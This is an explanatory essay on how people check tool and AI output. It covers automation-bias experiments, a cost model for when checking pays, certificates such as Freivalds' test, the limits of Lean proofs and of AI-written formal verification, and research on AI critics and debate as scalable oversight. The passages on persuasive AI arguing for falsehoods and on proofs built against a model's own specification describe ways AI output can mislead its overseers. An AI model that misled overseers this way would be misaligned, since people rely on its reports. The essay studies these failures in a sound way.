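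Mathematica found some negative determinants, which wasn't suspicious in itself, because the conjecture might have been false. By luck, another of the three mathematicians was using a rival program, Maple, and when he checked the supposed counterexamples, he found that they weren't. They went through their own algorithms from scratch and concluded that one of the two programs must be wrong, but they couldn't yet say which.

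Two further results suggested that the error was in Mathematica. It also produced "counterexamples" to Karlin and Szegő's original theorem, which had been proved and so could have none. And it gave different answers when it ran the same calculation twice.

To convince other people, they built a simpler example from a 14-by-14 table of random integers between −99 and 99. They multiplied each column by a huge power of ten and added a small random number to every entry. Mathematica gave the determinant of one such table as about −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸, and on a second try as about −8.16 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸. Maple and a third program, Sage, both gave about 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶². Mathematica's answers had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large in magnitude.

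Someone who knows how determinants behave can estimate this one, even though nobody has a feel for numbers with nearly ten thousand digits. Multiplying a column by a number multiplies the determinant by that number. The powers of ten in the example multiply to 10⁹⁷³³, and the small numbers added afterwards change almost nothing, so the answer should be the determinant of the original table followed by about 9,733 more digits. The determinant of a table that size usually has around 30 digits, so the answer should have about 9,763. Maple's answer has 9,763 digits, and Mathematica's answers have 9,769. This is the same kind of check as comparing 6,766 ÷ 12 with 12 × 600, but thinking of it takes a course in linear algebra.

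In their research, the mathematicians had no such estimate. They caught the error because they had a theorem that fixed the sign, a second program and a repeated run. Only the theorem required any mathematics. It let them check the sign of the answer, as the rule about multiplying two negatives could let the students check the sign of −9 × −7. Where the mathematicians had only a conjecture, their expertise gave them no reason to doubt the answer, and someone without Maple might have abandoned a true conjecture.

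A second program can also be wrong. In *Beyond the black box*, Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher (2016) confirm that Sage (also called SageMath) computes the trio's determinant correctly, but they also describe a Sage bug, found in January 2013, that affected determinants of large integer matrices. Comparing two programs works as long as they don't make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues relied on this too when they compared compilers.

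Being able to do the tool's work by hand was little help in most of these cases. It would have helped with small numerical slips like 648, which redoing the division reliably catches, but the mathematicians couldn't have computed their determinants on paper. They needed to know what had to be true of the answer. Similarly, the nurse needs to know what a sensible dose is, and the neuroradiologist needs to know what a harmless loop looks like. The shop owner who asked for a list of customers can see that Chloe is missing if she remembers her, while an SQL expert who has never heard of Chloe would find nothing wrong with the list. The expert would be more likely to notice if the query also let strangers read the customers' addresses, though the results with the 44 developers suggest that it would be unwise to count on this.

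## Why capable users stop checking

The mathematicians who relied on Mathematica could have caught its error just by repeating a calculation, but they had no reason to try while they trusted it. Many people who could catch a tool's errors stop looking for them, and then their skill doesn't help.

Much of the early research on this was about aircraft cockpits, where people monitor automatic systems that seldom fail. *Complacency* means monitoring an automated system less closely than its actual error rate warrants. *Automation bias* leads people to miss problems the tool didn't flag (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong recommendations (errors of commission). Dratsch and colleagues found this bias in radiologists.

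### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people do a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people the system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

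After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently with either kind of system. So they could see the failures, but missed them when they had other things to do.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared people with and without an imperfect aid. She also published the experiment with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or their plane passed a marker on a map.

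Half the students also had a display that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka had told these students that the display could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
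| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid hardly ever missed the six unannounced events, so the events weren't hard to see. Of the students with the aid, all but one followed at least one wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

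The aid still improved their overall performance. With it, they made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would do more harm than good once it was wrong more than about one time in five. They would probably watch a less reliable aid more closely, though, and this count treats every event as equally important. In a real cockpit, missing one engine failure could matter more than all the correct responses the aid added.

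### Failing to look

Skitka's students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so overconfidence in the machine doesn't fully explain their errors. The aid announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. Students made more errors of both kinds if they agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map.

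Or perhaps people see both the gauge and the computer's message but give the message too much weight. To test this, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine plane. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. She told them how often each source was right, varied the figures, and asked which engine they would shut down. The great majority followed the more reliable source, and on average they showed no preference for the computer. A similar scenario about a car gave the same average result.

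Skitka concludes that the students in the simulation probably followed wrong instructions because they hadn't looked at the gauges, rather than because they had looked and disbelieved them. The evidence is indirect, since the students who chose an engine on paper had no joystick to operate. But the conclusion fits the earlier finding that people caught failures well when they had nothing else to do.

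It would also explain why expertise protects users only partly. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that experts become complacent as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it. They also find automation bias in both groups, and in teams as well as individuals. A false mark on a brain scan at least prompts a neuroradiologist to use her knowledge, but she gets no such prompt when the software misses something.

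### When a check is worth its cost

People who stop checking aren't always making a mistake. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a tool's output is wrong with probability *e*, and that a user who checks it catches an error with probability *d*. A missed error costs *L*, and a check costs *k*. On average, a check saves *e* × *d* × *L*, so checking pays when

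*e* · *d* · *L* > *k*.

Suppose a user who checks the tool's output catches 60% of errors, a missed error costs $100 and a check costs $1. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $100 = $3 on average, so she should check. If it is wrong 1% of the time, a check saves only $0.60, less than it costs. Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 1.7%.

| Situation | *e* | *d* | *L* | Average saving from a check | Worth a cost of 1? |
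|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable tool | 0.05 | 0.6 | 100 | 3 | Yes |
| More reliable tool | 0.01 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6 | No |
| More reliable tool, costlier mistakes | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 6 | Yes |
| Fairly reliable tool, less skilled user | 0.05 | 0.15 | 100 | 0.75 | No |

So a skilled user can reasonably stop checking when her tool improves, even though she knows some of its answers will be wrong. She isn't complacent by the definition above, because the tool's real error rate is now too low to justify checking.

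She can go wrong by misjudging *L*. Suppose she uses an AI-written formula to make rough price estimates, and learns from experience that it isn't worth checking. Later she uses the same formula in a tax return, where a mistake costs ten times as much. The formula looks the same, so nothing reminds her to check it.

Low skill reduces the value of checking. A beginner who catches only 15% of errors saves 0.75 per check with the less reliable tool, so by this rule she shouldn't check, though an expert using the same tool should. The tool is still risky for her, because its unchecked errors cost her 5 per output on average. She might do better to pay the expert, whose check saves 3, or to stop using the tool for that job.

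A beginner will also tend to think the tool is better than it is. If she checks a hundred outputs and five are wrong, she will find fewer than one of the errors on average, while the expert will find three. Someone who never checks may notice an error only if it causes trouble that she can trace to the tool.

The cost *k* includes whatever the user has to neglect while she checks. A user with nothing else to do loses almost nothing by glancing at a gauge, but a pilot loses a moment of steering. Errors of omission are especially demanding to guard against. A pilot can check a wrong instruction once, when it appears, but she has to keep looking for unannounced problems because they could arise at any time.

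### What people who use AI at work say

Workers' reasons for not checking AI output match the model quite well. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Respondents described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically about 59% of them. Thinking critically could mean refining the request or editing the result as well as checking it.

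To explain why they sometimes hadn't, 83 people said they trusted or relied on the AI, which amounts to assuming a low *e*. Another 55 considered the task trivial, so *L* was small. Forty-four were short of time, which raises *k*, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Fifty-eight found it hard to inspect the output, for instance because they didn't know the subject well enough, so *d* was low. Eleven said it wasn't their job, and one of them wrote marketing copy with ChatGPT and left the checking to another part of the team. By contrast, a pharmacist double-checked a professional record because a mistake might have led to suspension.

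Lee and colleagues also asked people to rate, on five-point scales, how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it themselves and that they could evaluate the result. With other factors held constant, each extra point of confidence in the AI halved the odds that someone reported thinking critically. If the chance had been 60%, it would fall to about 43%. The odds rose by about 30% for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task, and by about 36% for each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the result.

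Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that confidence in AI may lead to overreliance. It may, but checking less on tasks the AI does well is the right strategy under the model. The survey didn't record whether the AI's answers were right, so its results can't show whether people's confidence was well placed or complacent. It also relied on people to remember and report their own thinking. People's general trust in AI made no detectable difference after the analysis accounted for their confidence in it for the particular task, which suggests that they were at least judging task by task.

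### Following a chatbot's wrong answer

Experimenters can test how well people judge an AI's answers by controlling when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. A few seconds of addition would show them the mistake, because a 10-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

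About two-thirds of the participants could consult ChatGPT. Shaw and Nave had secretly set it up to give the right answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest, each with a short explanation. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. These figures include the many puzzles on which people didn't consult it. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence rating from 65% to 77%.

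Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. Although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people with access to it still averaged about 51%, better than those without it. Skitka's students also did better overall with an unreliable aid. How much people benefit depends on how well they do alone. Someone who would have solved every puzzle unaided can't improve by using the chatbot, and will do worse if they follow its wrong answers.

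Ability did offer some protection. The odds of following a wrong answer fell by about three-quarters with each standard deviation increase in score on a short intelligence test, but more than tripled with each standard deviation increase in trust in AI.

Experience teaches people to trust an AI that keeps misleading them less only if they find out that they were misled. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, discuss five of them with an AI and then update their answers. The AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

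When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the always-right AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Students who tried the two-option questions beforehand got only 47% right. Most people therefore couldn't use their own knowledge to judge the AI, and without feedback, repeated conversations taught them little about its accuracy. They began by relying on it heavily and became more skeptical only when they saw evidence of errors.

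### Getting people to look

Feedback worked well for Jones and colleagues, but their clearest test used an AI that was always wrong. Shaw and Nave combined feedback with payment for correct answers in a later experiment, and people still did worse when the AI's answer was wrong. A user who learns that an AI is right about half the time still doesn't know which answers to believe. Real tools are usually right, so feedback on past answers helps even less in spotting the next wrong one. In much everyday work, nobody supplies feedback promptly.

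Paying people for accuracy also has a limited effect on its own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments that offered people advice from an AI that was usually wrong. Without payment for accuracy, people with the AI answered more questions and felt more confident than people without it, but were right about a third as often. When they were paid for accuracy, people with the AI consulted it less, answered more accurately and said "I don't know" somewhat more often, but they were still far less willing to say it than people who had no AI.

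Telling people to check has little effect. In a second experiment with the flight simulation, Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Some students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some worked in pairs.

The order to verify, the on-screen reminder and the second person made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Learning about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training can't prevent automation bias is therefore too strong if it means training has no effect. Perhaps training helped with wrong instructions because each instruction prompted people to check, whereas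 nothing prompted them when the aid missed an event.

An explanation gives the user something to check, which can help someone who works through it, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who doesn't. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its wrong answers, and people still followed most of them. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI was considerably more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer, and that the AI was little more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood.

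Another idea is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues all did this and also rated their confidence. Without feedback, many still changed their minds after seeing the answers of an AI that was always wrong. The experiments had no comparison group that consulted the AI first, so committing to an answer may still have helped somewhat. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which making people wait for the AI's output, or interact with it, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did.

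The details of such interruptions matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested two kinds of prompt on people reviewing an AI's writing plans and drafts, one about assumptions and one posing what-if questions. People missed the fewest errors with the assumptions prompt and the most with the what-if prompt, but neither group differed reliably from people who saw no prompt. Users may put up with an interruption that helps them catch errors, but a what-if question that doesn't help them only adds work.

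Designers can also hide the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some people saw a model's two leading answers to a question, while others worked on smaller parts of the problem without seeing its answers. Seeing the two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. Working on the parts didn't produce this imbalance. However, people who did so were 25.1 points less accurate than those who saw the answers on questions the model got right, and not reliably more accurate on questions it got wrong.

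Parasuraman and colleagues found that people watched a system more closely when its reliability kept changing, which suggests a different approach. An employer could plant errors in a tool's output and reveal them after the user's review, before they did any harm. This would also measure *d*. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, they would probably catch about 60% of similar real ones.

But planted errors don't make real ones more common. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, a check in the model still costs 1 and saves 0.6, so the employer loses 0.4 each time planted errors lead someone to check. Planting errors is worthwhile if users have been underestimating *e* or *L*, but otherwise it makes them do checks they were right to skip.

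The same user would lose less by checking a random sample. If she checked one output in 20, she would be only 0.02 worse off per output after counting the errors she caught, and she would eventually notice if an update had made the tool worse. But even if the error rate rose to 5%, she would need about 33 checks on average to find one error, and by then she would have used the tool more than 600 times. A company that pooled the checks of a hundred employees would find an error after each of them had used the tool about seven times.

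## Checking a result without redoing or understanding the work

Sampling saves money because most checks are expensive. But some results have a check that costs far less than the work itself and catches nearly every error. A user can then check every answer, even if she doesn't know how the tool found it.

Suppose she asks a computer algebra system for an integral of xeˣ, and it returns (x − 1)eˣ. An integral in this sense, or antiderivative, is a function whose derivative (its rate of change) is xeˣ. Finding one by hand takes a technique such as integration by parts, but checking one only takes differentiation. The derivative of x − 1 is 1, and eˣ is its own derivative, so by the product rule

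d/dx [(x − 1)eˣ] = 1 · eˣ + (x − 1) · eˣ = xeˣ.

Differentiating an antiderivative shows whether it is correct, even if the software produced it by guesswork. Differentiation is easier than integration because a short list of rules is enough to differentiate any formula built from the standard functions. Integration has no comparably short list, and some simple formulas, such as e^(−x²), have no antiderivative that can be written using those functions.

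A *certificate* is extra information, or a property of the answer itself, that makes a result easy to check. The antiderivative needs nothing extra, because the user can differentiate it and compare the result with the original function. In other cases the tool has to supply the extra information. A user told only that 8,051 isn't prime has to look for factors herself, but if the tool also gives 8,051 = 83 × 97, she can confirm the claim with one multiplication.

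A check may confirm only part of what the user wants to know. If the software solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and gives only x = 2, the user can substitute 2 and get 4 − 10 + 6 = 0, which confirms that 2 is a solution. But this check doesn't show that 3 is also a solution.

### A random test for matrix products

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check matrix multiplication. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of A and B, each a table with n rows and n columns. The checker picks a list r of n random digits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If the two differ, C is wrong.

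Here is a small example with one mistake. The bottom-right entry of C should be 50.

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  51 |
```

There are four possible choices of r, all equally likely:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
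| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

The test catches this mistake half the time, and it does at least as well for any wrong C of any size. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The test can pass only if row i of D times r is zero. With the other digits of r fixed, changing the jth digit from 0 to 1 changes that product by the nonzero entry, so the product can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most ½.

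A correct C always passes. After 20 rounds, each with fresh random digits, the probability that a wrong C has passed all of them is at most (½)²⁰, or less than one in a million.

Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, and each multiplication takes about 2n² additions and multiplications. The usual way of computing the whole product takes about 2n³. For Leiserson's matrices, where n is 4,096, one round takes about 100 million operations and 20 rounds take about 2 billion, compared with 137 billion for the product. In the model for when checking is worthwhile, *d* is almost 1 and *k* is less than a sixtieth of the effort of redoing the work.

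The same test works on the slow Python program and on Intel's library, and the user doesn't need to know about caches or vector instructions. She needs to choose r after receiving C, since someone who knew r in advance could prepare a wrong answer that passes. If the program rounds its numbers, she also has to allow for small differences between A(Br) and Cr. The test checks only whether C equals AB. If she needed BA, which is usually a different matrix, C will pass and still be the wrong answer.

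### When the check passes and the answer is wrong

A similar problem can arise in calculus, where the check is so simple that people may forget its conditions. The derivative of −1/x is 1/x², so −1/x passes the test for an antiderivative. To find the area under 1/x² between −1 and 1, a student would normally take the antiderivative's value at the right end and subtract its value at the left end:

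(−1/1) − (−1/(−1)) = −1 − 1 = −2.

But 1/x² is positive wherever it is defined, so the area can't be negative. The differentiation and the subtraction were both right, but they can't be combined here, because the theorem that connects antiderivatives with areas requires the antiderivative to work on the whole interval, and −1/x has no value at 0. The area is infinite. Between 0.01 and 1 it is already 99, and it grows without limit as the starting point moves toward 0.

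The student can notice this error from the minus sign, but she won't always have such a clue. The ordinary integral of 1/x from −1 to 2 doesn't exist either, for the same reason, but the antiderivative ln|x| gives ln 2, or about 0.69. A small positive total looks reasonable because 1/x is negative to the left of zero and positive to the right.

To avoid both mistakes, she has to know the theorem's conditions and look for places where the function becomes unbounded. Knowing how the software finds antiderivatives wouldn't help, and practice at finding them by hand would help only if it included examples like these.

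### What software tests leave out

Most programs have no check as good as Freivalds' test. Programmers usually run a program on some examples and compare the output with what they expect. The C function that adds a 25% tip to a bill in whole dollars correctly gives $25 for a bill of $20, $50 for $40 and $125 for $100. For $22 it gives $27 instead of $27.50, because dividing whole numbers in C drops the remainder. A programmer who tested only multiples of four would miss this error.

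She could try every possible bill, since there are only about 4.3 billion. But a function that takes two numbers of this size has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

She also needs a way to tell whether each output is right, which programmers call an *oracle*. Fuzzing tools, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs, often use a very simple one. They report any input that crashes the program. Almost no program should crash, so this check works without any information about what the program is for. The customer list that leaves out Chloe easily passes this kind of test. Such an omission is a *logic bug*, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. The paper notes that logic bugs rarely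 cause the failures that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of finding them with language models, of which the simplest worked best.

Sometimes a programmer can write rules that replace the list of expected answers. For a sorting program, she can require every output to be in order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. She needs the second rule because a program that always returns an empty list would pass the first. Only a correctly sorted list passes both. Neither rule depends on how the program sorts, so someone who has never studied sorting can use them to check any sorting program's output, though only one output at a time.

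### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof can cover every input at once, but someone has to be able to trust it. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematics has a "trust bottleneck" because no researcher can personally verify every result. Programs called proof assistants do much of this checking. Lean, introduced in 2013, is one of the most popular.

A person or an AI writes a claim and its proof in Lean's language. Lean expands the proof into a fully detailed form called a proof term, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. In *Lean*, notes for an MIT course, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the kernel as trusted and the proof terms as untrusted. If an AI makes a mistake in a proof, or the software that expands it has a bug, the kernel should reject the result. A formal proof is therefore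 a certificate for a theorem, and checking it takes no insight even if finding it took years.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), adds in *Lean* that people can export a proof and have it checked independently. This guards against bugs in the kernel itself, much as the three mathematicians used Maple to check Mathematica.

The kernel can't tell whether the claim is the one its author meant to prove. Here are two small theorems about the tip:

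```
theorem tip_20 : 20 + 20 / 4 = 25 := rfl
theorem tip_22 : 22 + 22 / 4 = 27 := rfl
```

The claim is between the colon and `:=`, and Lean uses `rfl` to check that both sides have the same value. Lean accepts both theorems. By default, it treats the numbers in them as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and its division for natural numbers drops the remainder, as C's does. The second theorem is therefore true, but it gives the wrong amount for a 25% tip on a $22 bill, which is $5.50.

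noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company's review of a set of formal proofs, calls the outcome of such an error "a theorem that is true and off target". Nothing fails, so a person has to read the formal statement and compare it with the original conjecture.

The reader should also check for unproved steps. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof and add axioms, which are claims that Lean accepts without proof. Both are useful in a draft, but a finished proof that contains `sorry` or an extra axiom may prove nothing. noze found neither in the ten main files it examined, which relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

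gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, warns that many people who produce proofs with AI are new to Lean and may trust anything that compiles. The post recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder, using separate tools to confirm that the proofs establish exactly those statements, and having human experts sign off on the statements. The experts then have a few pages to read instead of the whole proof.

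### Mathematics in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

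A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but a proof assistant's kernel would reject any step that depended on it. Some of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proofs. People have to check the others by reading them or formalizing them later. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but it includes only errors that were found within a day.

Later that month, the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians had accepted for decades. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them all. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.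 Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

The agents' work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy, and Axiom had to resolve them. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for it and used an alternative route. The classification still held, so the experts had been right about the theorem, although they had missed some mistakes in its proof.

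Nobody will read the new proof either, because reading it at one line per second, without sleep, would take about 500 days. A mathematician who wants to rely on it can read the final statement and the definitions behind it. She doesn't need to follow the 15,000-page argument, which very few people have ever done. But she does need to know a good deal of group theory, because the statement names 26 exceptional groups and several infinite families, and an error in a definition could change what the theorem means. For example, if the definition of a simple group accidentally ruled out every group, any claim about all simple groups would be true but useless.

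### Proofs about software

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read its proof, discuss it and use it. They thought this would never happen with proofs about programs, because those are long and dull. They were right that few people want to read such proofs, but a proof assistant's kernel can check them however dull they are.

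The work of writing the proofs remained a serious obstacle. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI has now greatly reduced this work, but in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) thinks it has also made proofs more necessary, because people don't fully understand the programs that AI agents write.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, including some that had gone undetected for years. The proofs cover the compiled code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

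The project began with existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes each random input to part of the library. Instead of running it on millions of inputs, Claude proved what would happen on all of them, up to a limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the conditions, and each of them leaves something out:

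| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points in the 123 libraries | Code that those entry points never reach |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong output from a program that exits normally |
| A model of a RISC-V processor running Linux | Other processors, and any difference between the model and a real machine |

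Within these limits, the guarantee is much stronger than any that fuzzing can give. Attackers often use memory errors to take over computers, so ruling them out is valuable even if the library has other faults. But an image library that turned every photograph upside down could still satisfy the proofs. Someone who reads only that Claude "verified" the library might expect the proofs to cover more than memory errors.

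Even a proof that a program's output is always right depends on the software beneath it. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a data compression library, from C to Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run, which the proof hadn't covered. Csmith also found CompCert's errors outside the part that the developers had proved.

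Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about these methods but isn't much reassured to hear that a system has been "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean many different things. A user should ask which property the proof establishes and what it assumes. She can often understand the answers even if she can't read the proof.

Writing down the right property may now be harder than proving it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a model to formalize some of Anthropic's code. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, accept that the bugs were real and explain that formalizing a program forces people and models to state their assumptions. But they say that such a run doesn't establish that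 the code is correct, because the proof applies only to the model's own description of the program and the specification the model wrote.

The shop owner's list shows how this can go wrong. An agent that assumes she wants only buyers might write the query, specify that "every customer with a purchase appears once, newest first", and prove that the query meets this specification. The proof would be correct, but the list would still omit Chloe, who has never bought anything. The owner can't read SQL or a formal specification. She could read an accurate English translation of the specification, which might remind her of the customers who have never bought anything. If the same agent writes the translation, she also has to trust that it matches the specification.

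### Judging work that has no certificate

Suppose the owner next asks whether to open a second shop. She can't confirm the answer with a calculation. If she follows the advice and the shop fails, she will find out a year later, and she still won't know whether a different shop would have done better. Design often has the same problem. An engineer can check that a staircase will carry the load, but not that people will like using it.

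Parts of such work can still have certificates. The owner can check that the figures in a business plan add up, that a quoted rent is correct and that a source contains what the plan attributes to it. A plan that fails these checks is suspect, but it may pass them all and still rest on a poor judgment about how many customers would come.

Researchers have tested whether other AI systems can help people judge the rest, for example by writing critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained to criticize code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms. These reviewers could program, though, so they could reject some bad criticisms. A beginner might accept a false alarm, as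 the inexperienced radiologists accepted a false mark on a scan.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a non-expert who would struggle to find a flaw can easily understand it once an opponent has pointed it out. If so, defending a false answer is harder than defending a true one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges difficult questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. This difference in access stood in for a difference in expertise. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Judges became better at identifying the truth when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters.

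The judges might have done well only because someone had told them about the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, offers a better comparison, because its judges heard either two people debating or a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time. They were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time with a single adviser. A user with only one adviser doesn't hear the other side's best argument, and Jones and colleagues similarly found that a single AI was almost as persuasive in conversation when it argued for a falsehood as when it argued for the truth.

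Not every such experiment has worked. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people arguments for two competing answers to similar reading questions, followed by a round of counterarguments. These people did no better than those who saw no arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*). Longer or more skillful debates may explain the later successes, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

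The successful experiments also gave the judges something close to a certificate. Debaters could quote from the story, and in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, software marked the quotations that appeared in it. A judge who sees the sentence in which a character leaves the house doesn't need to read the rest to know that she left. Many expert questions can't be settled by a quotation like this. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges instead of people. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone. When everyone had the same information, the results were mixed. A patient listening to two doctors disagree about her scan is closer to the second situation, because she can see the same image but can't interpret it as they can.

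## Learning algebra by hand before using computer algebra

A student who uses software to find an antiderivative still needs enough calculus to check the result and use it correctly. Teachers disagree about whether she should first learn to find antiderivatives by hand.

The best-known rule for when students should use computer algebra comes from Bruno Buchberger, a mathematician who invented an algorithm that such software uses to solve sets of equations. His paper *Should Students Learn Integration Rules?* (1990) divides the teaching of each topic into two phases. Students first learn the theory behind an algorithm and work through examples in detail (the "white-box" phase), then let software solve the problems (the "black-box" phase). Teachers still refer to the paper. In a January 2026 mailing list discussion about students who get an AI to do their calculus homework, Eduardo O. (2026)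 replied with a link to it.

### White boxes and black boxes

In a lecture for teachers, Buchberger (2016) argues that whether students should use mathematical software depends on how well they know the topic. He sees no sense in using software for a topic that is new to them, or in refusing to use it once they have mastered the topic. He therefore disagrees with both "purists", who oppose software because they think it spoils students, and "populists", who favor it because they think it frees them.

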